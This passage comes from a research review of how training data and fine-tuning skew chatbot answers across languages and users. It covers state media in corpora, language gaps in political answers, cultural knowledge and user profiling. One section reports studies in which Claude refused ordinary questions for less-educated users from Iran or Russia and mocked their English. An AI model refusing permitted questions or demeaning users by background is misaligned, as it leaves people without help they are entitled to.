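Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The others included pages from a site for reading novels and from a machinery company. Most shared some passages with the articles rather than reprinting them in full, and the researchers think this is mainly because official phrases spread across the Chinese internet. The 1.64 per cent therefore measures how far official wording has spread, and would include a page that quoted a government statement to criticise it.

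OpenAI and Anthropic could have filtered such text out, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and gave the first ten words of each to five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. They counted a phrase as memorised if changing less than 40 per cent of the characters would turn the model's ending into the real one. The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as many as in a comparison set of common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

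A model might complete a slogan correctly just because slogans are predictable. To check, the researchers looked up how the openings continued in about 9.5 million web documents. Only one continuation appeared for 44 per cent of the ordinary openings, compared with about 6 per cent of the official ones, so the official phrases were, if anything, harder to guess. They were therefore very probably in the models' training data, though not necessarily from newspapers, since the same phrases appear all over the Chinese web.

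### Adding state media to a model

Neither result shows that the text affects a model's opinions. To test this, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 Meta model whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on ordinary Chinese web pages, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated media. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English.

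The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese. GPT-4o then compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China. If the extra text made no difference, GPT-4o would choose each model's answer about half the time. After the copy was retrained on 6,400 examples of scripted news, GPT-4o chose its answer almost 80 per cent of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so they totalled at most about 3.3 million tokens, compared with 6.3 trillion in CulturaX across all its languages.

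The other two copies also became more favourable to China, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 examples, the copy trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democratic country, while the copy trained on unscripted news described a "hybrid" system. The copy trained on web pages still called China autocratic, but it also answered that Chinese local elections are fair and that the country has a multi-party system, so the skew does not come only from text that the government wrote.

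The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative part of the experiment, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar subjects. But they were matched only loosely, on topics as broad as "local politics", and the scripted articles may simply have said more about national leaders.

The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in other languages, including English. Of the other languages, Japanese showed the largest effect, followed by Korean. Both share some written tokens with Chinese. The effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

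Fine-tuning in English did not remove what the model had learned from the Chinese text. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the same instructions into Chinese, even though they had not chosen the instructions to correct political bias. Developers fine-tune commercial chatbots far more heavily and in many languages, so the effect may be smaller in them. Training Llama on the state media last may also have exaggerated the effect, because models tend to retain recent text better. A commercial model may be trained on such text at any point among trillions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as a simulation of how ChatGPT was made.

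### The same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese text mainly influences answers in Chinese, a commercial model should give more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. On questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance, although the Chinese prompt produced clearly more favourable answers to some of these questions and clearly less favourable answers to others.

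A larger test used language models as judges and covered 828 questions about six countries. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's more capable model had the higher percentage. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but their answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Correcting the judges' scores against a sample of human ratings made little difference.

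These percentages count how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a slight difference in tone in every pair would score 100 per cent. As a reference point, the researchers compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer is subject to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99 per cent of the questions.

Questions such as "Is China a dictatorship?" may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users shared in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. Waight and colleagues estimate that 1.7 per cent of its Chinese-language conversations begin with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such requests, nearly half asked the model to write something, such as a school essay, and about 30 per cent asked for information or an opinion. One user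 asked why Chongqing was the safest city in China.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, along with 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. So people do ask questions that bring out the difference, but the study did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

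### Beyond China

The sixth study looked for the same pattern in 37 countries. In each, at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of a national language live in that country, so its media should strongly influence text in that language. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models about each country, its institutions and its politicians, in that language and in English. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

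The local-language answer was the more favourable one more often in countries with less press freedom. In countries with the freest media, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the local language. The pattern held with five other measures of media freedom, though it was weaker for questions about named politicians. It generally disappeared when the models answered questions about the United States or China in the same languages, so it is not just a tendency to answer more favourably in some languages whatever the subject.

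Countries with unfree media also differ from the others in many other ways, and the study covers only 37 countries. Some of the languages represent their countries poorly. The study uses Afrikaans for South Africa, where it is the first language of a minority, and Hindi for India, where much of the press publishes in other languages.

Waight and colleagues also tested a subject far from propaganda by asking three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. For countries whose schedule differs from the American one, GPT-4o gave the right age an estimated 8 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of the language's speakers lived there, and about 17 per cent if 98 per cent did. A health ministry's text seems to have more influence when most of the language's speakers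 live in its country, but even then American text usually outweighs it. A parent who trusted the answer could follow another country's schedule without knowing it.

The OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues provide replications of the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country study with models that were current in 2026. Independent work also shows that differences between languages persist in recent models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half the statements took Russia's side and half took Ukraine's. The score was

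balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements,

on a scale from −100 to 100. Every language came out on Ukraine's side, but the balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. When Chupilkin assigned the scores to countries by official language, they correlated with public opinion of Russia in 35 countries (0.57) and with aid to Ukraine as a share of the economy among 41 donors (−0.71).

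Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training data may be responsible, but did not examine any training data. The balance nearest to zero, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. The country's close military ties to Russia might explain this result, but a model that understands Sango poorly might also give both sides less extreme ratings. Poor understanding is a much less likely explanation for the 26-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian.

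### How strong each link is

Only the Llama experiment changed the training text and measured the effect on answers. The searches of CulturaX and the memorised phrases show that official wording was available to commercial models and was very probably in their training data. The comparisons between languages are also experiments, but they varied the prompt, not the training text. They prove that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but they don't establish the cause.

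Fine-tuning by the developer is one possible reason for the gap between languages. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's strong preference for China appeared only after fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious motive to favour Beijing in Chinese, but they could produce a gap by accident. OpenAI has acknowledged testing some of its safeguards only in English. If a developer trained a model more thoroughly in English to give balanced political answers, its answers in other languages would stay closer to what it learned in pretraining.

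But uneven fine-tuning would not by itself explain the 37-country pattern. Developers probably give little attention to small languages like Estonian and Icelandic, just as they do to Turkmen, yet only countries with unfree media tend to get more favorable answers in their own languages. The obvious source of this slant is the text in those languages. It is plausible that models learn the slant in pretraining and that limited fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

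It is harder to separate the state's influence from that of people who sincerely hold similar views. Chinese writers may praise their country without being told to, as writers elsewhere do. Censorship also obscures the difference, because it removes criticism from the ordinary web pages that served as a comparison in the Llama experiment. A model may also have learned that people who write in Chinese tend to expect certain answers. It would then be adapting to the likely reader, as a sycophantic chatbot does, and state media would only partly explain its answers.

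The choice of English as the baseline also matters, because a gap between answers in two languages does not show which is further from the truth, and English-language coverage of China has its own slants. Waight and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the 37-country study with Spanish and Chinese as baselines. The results held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese was the baseline.

Waight and colleagues concede that no one study is decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. They seem right that an effect exists. Its size in a commercial chatbot is unknown, because nobody has compared ChatGPT with a version pretrained without state media. An outsider could get closer to an answer by putting the questions to an open model's base and fine-tuned versions in both languages, to see whether the gap between languages was there before fine-tuning.

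### State media across the web and in search results

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much state media training corpora contain in other languages. It draws on 118 million state media pages from two large open corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2. About half are repeat captures of the same pages. The paper uses an existing database to separate outlets whose editorial line a government controls from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The table gives state media's share of all pages in some languages. The last column multiplies the paper's figure by the government-controlled outlets' share of state media.

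| Language | Pages from all state media | Pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64 per cent that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora and counted different things. Li and colleagues looked only at the addresses of state media websites, so they missed official wording that other sites had copied. Their figures for other languages may be too low for the same reason.

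Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of English state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Their share of all English pages rose much less, from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent, because state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of the total. The controlled share of state media pages changed most sharply after late 2024, mainly because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages. A new label for the American agency that runs Voice of America also contributed. With labels from 2022, the controlled share of state media pages rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

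State media can also reach an answer through search, even if it wasn't in the training data. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, articles retrieved by a search and asked which country the territory belonged to. In one version, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media, a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian state media, and so on.

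The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the model was trained on. English-language articles, which governments aim at foreigners, had a stronger effect than articles in the country's own language. The researchers compared the answers with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory and in the languages of rival claimants. After training on the English articles, two of the models agreed with the controlling country's version more than twice as often as with the rivals' versions.

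When the search drew on state media from all the claimants, answers became more consistent across languages but agreed with Wikipedia least often. Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of factual accuracy, but who owns a disputed territory is not a simple fact, and Wikipedia is only one source. The experiment also gave the models only state media, whereas an ordinary web search would usually return other sources too. It comes closest to real use in languages where one government's outlets supply much of the news. The models were old, and newer ones may be better at weighing a source's motives.

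### Removing the text before pretraining

Developers can try to keep such text out of the base model. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, did this for a 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 European languages. To keep out Russian propaganda, they first excluded websites on blacklists like the one kept by Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so they used a program to sort that text into 200 clusters by topic and removed every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

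The findings from China suggest why the blacklists were not enough. If only 12 per cent of the pages with official wording come from government and news sites, a list of such sites will miss most of the pages. Removing whole topics catches more, but it also removes independent Russian journalism and ordinary history writing. The base model may then learn less about these subjects in Russian, or rely on text about them in other languages.

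Bergmanis and colleagues evaluated the base model on five benchmarks of grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, none of which would reveal a change in its political answers. An experiment by Tice and colleagues gives some reason to expect such a change. When they filtered most discussion of AI out of the training data, their base model chose misaligned actions less often, although fine-tuning narrowed the difference. Testing a propaganda filter in the same way would require training a second model on the unfiltered text and fine-tuning both models identically.

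## Audits of answer quality across groups of users

The studies of state media found that the language of a question can change a chatbot's political answers. The language can also make answers less accurate, as can the user's writing style and any information about the user that the model is given or infers. Auditors usually vary one of these factors while keeping the request the same. Most of them test finished chatbots, so they can measure a gap more easily than explain it.

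### Languages with little text online

On multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the best models now do almost as well in other languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a translated set of exam questions, as percentages of their English scores. The table compares two current models with two older ones from an earlier version of the same document. The Haiku models are the small, cheap ones.

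| Language | Opus 4.1 (older) | Fable 5.2 (current) | Haiku 4.5 (older) | Haiku 5.5 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.8% | 99.4% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 89.8% | 99.2% | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 80.3% | 98.5% | 52.7% | 87.0% |

The two versions used different translations of the test and different settings, so the size of the improvement is approximate. The current models also ran at their highest reasoning effort, which many users won't choose.

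High scores on such tests may be weak evidence of how well a model uses a language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models' scores on a test of regional knowledge in many languages had a correlation of 0.83 with their scores on an English knowledge test, but −0.26 with users' ratings of their answers in other languages. Six configurations are too few for a reliable correlation, but the models' errors supported the same conclusion. More than 96 per cent of one model's errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in knowledge, not misunderstandings of the question. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English. A model could therefore do well by working out the answer in English and choosing a letter, without writing anything in the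 language being tested.

Translating a sentence into another language and back tests writing as well as reading. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had 53 models do this with English sentences and 29 other languages. Three language models then compared each result with the original and rated how much of the meaning had survived, from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

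score = (rating − 1) / 4.

On the harder half of the sentences, the models averaged 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but only 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, so each tenfold fall in the amount of text went with a roughly similar loss of meaning, averaging about 0.12 between German and Fijian. Maltese scored 0.74, far more than its share would predict. Burkert and colleagues suggest that the models learned from documents carefully translated into Maltese because it is an official language of the European Union. If so, a modest amount of good text can make up for a lack of web pages.

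Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the oldest models in the study, released in May 2024, to 0.51 for the newest, released in June 2026. The average for high-resource languages had less room to rise and went from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in low-resource languages, still below the oldest models' average of 0.82 in high-resource languages.

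Burkert and colleagues work for RWS, which sells language services, but they had professional linguists check 300 of the ratings. For low-resource languages, the linguists and the models gave the same scores on average. A round-trip translation test can't show whether a model failed when translating into the other language or back from it, and a text sometimes comes back intact by luck despite a bad translation. Even so, Skorobogat and colleagues found a similar drop with a separate set of texts. Leading open models scored above 88 in high-resource languages and below 50 in low-resource ones, on a scale where a translation scoring under 80 should normally go to a human reviewer.

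da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, isolated reading by keeping the content, question and reference answer the same and changing only the language. Five models from different laboratories did worse in the 16 target languages than in English. Raters often disagreed about how good a particular answer was, but direct comparisons between answers supported the direction of the effect.

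Burkert and colleagues also had linguists write sentences that depended on rules absent from English, and kept the ones that several models got wrong. The 53 models flagged only 45 per cent of the errors in these sentences. They did much better on ordinary mistakes, so the main risk for people who use a chatbot to check their writing is that it may pass subtle errors as correct, even if it sounds fluent.

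Some languages also cost more to use. Providers charge by the token, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, cuts words from rarer languages into more pieces. The most expensive languages in the study needed 10 to 13 times as many tokens per character as English with Mistral's and NVIDIA's tokenizers, but at most 3.4 times as many with Google's. These ratios don't directly give the price of a document, because characters carry different amounts of meaning in different scripts. But the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's. Developers choose the tokenizer before pretraining, and fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged, so products built on the model usually have the same disparity.

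Differences in a chatbot's manner can also affect the quality of its answers. The Decoder reports an analysis by Anthropic in which Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and more likely to question assumptions and correct details in English and Russian. A Hindi speaker with a mistaken belief might get encouragement where an English speaker would get a correction. According to hilaryan in *One Model, Many Personalities*, Anthropic's researchers suspect that these differences come from the amount and kind of training text in each language, but they are not yet sure how many of them are desirable.

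### Where the language gap comes from

Testing the base model as well as the chatbot gives a more direct answer. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests both in 101 languages, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows scores averaged over the largest model from each of six families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

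| Amount of text online | Languages | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| Large | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| Medium | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Little or none | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The top and bottom groups were 32.5 percentage points apart before fine-tuning and 32.0 points apart afterwards. Nearly all of the gap was therefore already in the base models.

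Fine-tuning cost every group about three or four points, but the same loss matters more in a language that the model barely knows. Chen and Jumelet therefore measure the loss as a share of what the base model knew beyond guessing:

share lost = (base accuracy − fine-tuned accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%).

In the largest Gemma 3 model, accuracy in English fell by 3.0 points from 99.2 per cent, a loss of about 6 per cent of the model's knowledge. Accuracy in Hebrew fell by 7.9 points from 92.2 per cent, a loss of about 19 per cent. The share lost ranged from 7 per cent for the top group of languages to 21 per cent for the bottom group. Larger Gemma 3 models lost less, but the loss was still greatest for the bottom group.

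Some of this loss may come from how it was measured. When Chen and Jumelet asked the models outright which sentence was correct, the base models averaged 70.1 per cent and the fine-tuned models 69.6 per cent. Fine-tuning may have changed the probabilities a chatbot gives to isolated sentences more than it changed the chatbot's grasp of grammar. The test also covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, which is a small part of knowing a language.

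Pretraining is the more likely cause of the language gap. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of how models handle rare information, explains that rare text causes few changes to the weights, and that later training on common text can overwrite them. The tokenizer adds to the problem by breaking up unfamiliar words. Fine-tuning probably adds a smaller loss when developers include few examples in a language, as Ryan and colleagues found for Bengali. To separate the two effects, a developer could train one copy of a base model on more ordinary text in a neglected language and another copy on more example conversations in it, then finish training both in the same way and test them.

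### Everyday life in different countries

A chatbot can be fluent in someone's language and still know little about how they live. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday knowledge of 16 countries and regions with questions about food, family, school, work, sport and holidays, such as what young children usually eat as a snack. Local people supplied the answers. The 16 models it tested, all now old, averaged 79 per cent on questions about the United States in English and 12 per cent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The models did better in a country's own language than in English when that language had plenty of text online, but worse when it had little.

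*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to new countries and languages and shows the same pattern in a later model, GPT-4.1 (2025), which it uses as a baseline. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's scores on short-answer questions.

| Place and local language | Asked in the local language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
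| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

The English column helps separate the effect of place from the effect of language. GPT-4.1 scored 24 points lower on Morocco than on France when both sets of questions were in English, so language alone can't explain the difference. Scores also varied by place in Tamil, with 65.2 per cent on Singapore and 38.6 per cent on Sri Lanka. Ireland is closer to a pure language problem, because the model scored 19 points higher on the same country in English than in Irish.

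The scores are probably too low in some languages, because the scoring accepts only answers that match the expected words. One team had people check its Persian answers and found that the automatic score was 18 points too low. GPT-4.1 also did far better when choosing from four options in English, scoring 84.9 per cent for Morocco and 97.4 per cent for France. However, the wrong options came from other countries, so a model could sometimes find the Moroccan answer by eliminating those it recognised as foreign.

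It is less clear whether this gap is closing. The top-ranked entry in the short-answer contest used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and looked up regional information before answering, yet it averaged 59.5 per cent on the new questions, the same as GPT-4.1. It scored higher than GPT-4.1 on Irish, 48.8 per cent against 41.0, but hardly any higher on Moroccan Arabic. Some entries got perfect scores on parts of the original test, but Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included that test, because it had been public since 2024. Comparing old and new models on the original questions could therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

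Missing pretraining text is the most likely cause, because people seldom write down what everyone around them already knows. Asking a base model the same question many times, as Gekhman and colleagues did, would help check this. If the base model sometimes gives the Moroccan answer and the chatbot never does, fine-tuning has probably suppressed it. If neither ever gives it, the information has to come from another source, such as search. One team in the contest found that search improved answers to questions about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes worsened answers to questions about Britain and the United States.

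A chatbot may know what people in a country value without adopting those values by default. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) studied the values GPT models express in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, the later version of which covers five models released between 2020 and 2024. They asked each model, in English, ten questions from international surveys of values. They placed the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression, and measured each model's distance from 107 countries and territories. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

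Telling GPT-4o to answer as an average person from a given country reduced the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the answers closer for 71 per cent of the countries. For Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36, so the model had learned something about Jordanian values, but its default answers didn't reflect it. For Finland, the same instruction increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, perhaps because the model exaggerated what makes Finns different.

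Fine-tuning may explain part of the default, since Ryan and colleagues found that it moved chatbots' opinions towards those of Americans. But GPT-3 already leaned towards self-expression, and Tao and colleagues describe it as developed without preference training, so preference training can't be the only cause. The English wording of the questions may also contribute. Asking the base and fine-tuned versions of one open model the same questions in several languages would help separate these explanations, if the base model could answer a questionnaire coherently.

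### How a person writes

Many people write to chatbots in a second language. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), a University of Michigan study, tested how this affects the replies, using a fluency-adjusted benchmark called *FABLE*. The researchers began with real requests for writing help that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. A language model translated each request into English several times, imitating different levels of skill in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation), each rated from 1 to 4. The researchers then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models.

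The models mostly did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to match the vocabulary and organisation of the request. Someone who asked for an email in simple, badly ordered English was likely to get a plainer and less well-organised email. A one-point rise in a dimension of fluency was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality on a five-point scale. Moving from the lowest level to the highest on one dimension would correspond to a rise of 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The effect of any one dimension is small, but a person who is weak in several could notice the difference.

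Another language model judged the quality of the answers. On a sample of 100, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two people's scores, which is good enough to detect a broad pattern but not to rank the five dimensions with confidence. In a second analysis, of pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was even associated with slightly worse answers. The learners were also simulated. A program translating Chinese produced all their mistakes, and real learners with other first languages make different ones. The study covered only the first reply. A real user can ask for changes, though Zhou and colleagues reasonably count the extra effort as a disadvantage.

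Content, one of the two dimensions with the strongest effects, covers the relevance and detail of the ideas, not just fluency. The translating model had instructions to make low-level requests vague or even off-topic, and a human editor would also give a worse answer to a vague request. That part of the gap comes from the user's wording, so no change to the model could fully remove it, although a chatbot could ask what the user meant.

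Models may match a user's style because pretraining rewards them for continuing a text in the same style. Fine-tuning on polished answers would then have removed the spelling mistakes but left the simple vocabulary. Nobody has shown this directly. The 34 models included OLMo models, so researchers could compare their published training stages to see when the matching appears. A simpler experiment would have a model rewrite each request in fluent English before answering it. If the answers improved, the original request contained information that the model had used poorly. Any remaining gap would come from what the request left out.

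Spelling and dialect can affect the quality of a model's answers even when the meaning is clear. Badhe and colleagues describe research on messages in Indian languages that people typed in Roman letters, as many do on their phones. Models did worse on these than on the same languages in their own scripts, even when they seemed to understand what the person wanted. Models also failed at reasoning problems in African American English that they could solve in standard English. These failures concern whether an answer is right, which is a separate problem from the covert prejudice that Barnhart and colleagues measured in what models associate with the writer.

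The user's wording is a poor explanation for these failures, since another person would have understood the request. Uneven training text is a more likely cause, but the unevenness could be in pretraining or in fine-tuning. In Ryan and colleagues' word game, gaps between dialects appeared only once the models had learned to play, which shows how hard it is to tell which stage is responsible. A useful test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same questions and answers, with the questions in several dialects for one copy and in standard English for the other. If the copy trained on several dialects closed the gap, the base model already had the ability and fine-tuning had failed to bring it out.

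### What the model knows about the user

A chatbot may answer the same question differently if it has information about the person asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old. They placed a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin. Science exams supplied 1,000 of the questions, and the other 817 came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

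On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers than when given no biography. On the science questions, GPT-4's small decline was not statistically significant, while Claude's accuracy fell significantly for less educated users. Accuracy dropped most for non-native speakers with little education. Country mattered less on its own. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians on both tests, while the other two models did essentially as well for Iranian and Chinese users as for Americans.

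Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent when it was given no user biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused them no more often than usual. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 44 per cent of Claude's replies to less educated users. Claude also refused to answer questions about subjects such as nuclear power, women's health and the 9/11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for others. Refusals account for some of Claude's lower accuracy because they were counted as failures to answer correctly.

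Missing knowledge can't explain why a model answers a question correctly for one user and not for another. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect both prejudice in the training text and preference training, in which people with little expertise may have rewarded answers that matched their own beliefs. Fine-tuning is the more likely source of the refusals, since the three companies' models differed so much and Claude sometimes wrote that it did not want to mislead someone from a small village. The imitations of broken English could instead come from pretraining, because a base model might follow a biography of an uneducated person with the answer that person would give. Running the same questions through the base version of Llama 3 8B would show whether accuracy already depended on the biography before fine-tuning.

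The test also differed from ordinary use, since few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. The researchers acknowledge that most of the user biographies were caricatures written by a language model, which may have exaggerated the effect. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can gather similar information about a user, but more gradually and usually with less emphasis on their schooling.

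OpenAI studied a much weaker signal, the user's first name, which ChatGPT can store in its memory. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. They compared names associated with men and women and with four racial groups, across six models and millions of replies. They found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of the replies, such as their accuracy or clarity.

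The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. A language model compared the two replies. Because replies vary by chance, the researchers subtracted the cases that reversed the stereotype. The net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent across a random sample of requests in English. It was higher for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it was above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1 per cent for the others. The language model's ratings matched people's well for gender but less well for race, so the results for race are less certain.

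These results are compatible with those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues. You can infer little about a person's education or command of English from a first name, and resending the same message under a new name doesn't capture differences in how people write. Because OpenAI's study used real requests, it is a better guide to ordinary conversations, but outsiders can't repeat it exactly because most of the conversations are private. A stronger test of stated identity would combine the two designs by storing realistic details about a person's work and schooling in a chatbot's memory, then asking it real questions with known answers.

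OpenAI could also test earlier versions of its models, so its study provides unusually valuable evidence about cause. Before reinforcement learning, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times as large across the four models and tasks examined. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. For this kind of bias, reinforcement learning weakened the base model's influence. The earlier versions had probably been through instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the stereotypes came from pretraining or from the example conversations. Eloundou and colleagues could find out by applying the same measure to the base models, which only OpenAI has.

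## Shared errors among products built on the same models

Auditing chatbots one at a time does not show whether people who get a wrong answer from one would get a right answer from another. Suppose two chatbots each give a wrong answer to 10 per cent of the people who ask a certain question. If their errors are independent, both fail about 1 per cent of people, so nine in ten of those who get a wrong answer from the first would get a right one from the second. If both have the same fault from the same base model, they may fail the same 10 per cent, and trying the second chatbot would help nobody. Separate audits would give the same 10 per cent error rate for each chatbot in both cases.

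*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant who was repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that all the employers used the same screening algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

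Few companies use exactly the same system, but many use systems that share parts. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues therefore widened the definition in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) to include systems that share training data or a foundation model. The wider definition covers the chatbots that the 2021 Stanford report had warned about.

### Measuring joint failure

Bommasani and colleagues call the harm outcome homogenization, and measure it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems erred independently:

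H = share of people whom every system fails / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

Here k is the number of systems and f₁ to f_k are their failure rates. An H of 1 means joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently, and an H of 2 means they are twice as common as that.

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both misjudge Alice and Bob and both judge Angelique and Bernardo correctly. Each system fails half the people, so if their errors were independent, both would fail the same person a quarter of the time. They do so half the time, twice the expected rate, so H is 2. Alice and Angelique belong to one social group and Bob and Bernardo to another, so both systems treat the groups equally. An audit that compared only the groups would find no problem, even though neither system judges Alice or Bob correctly.

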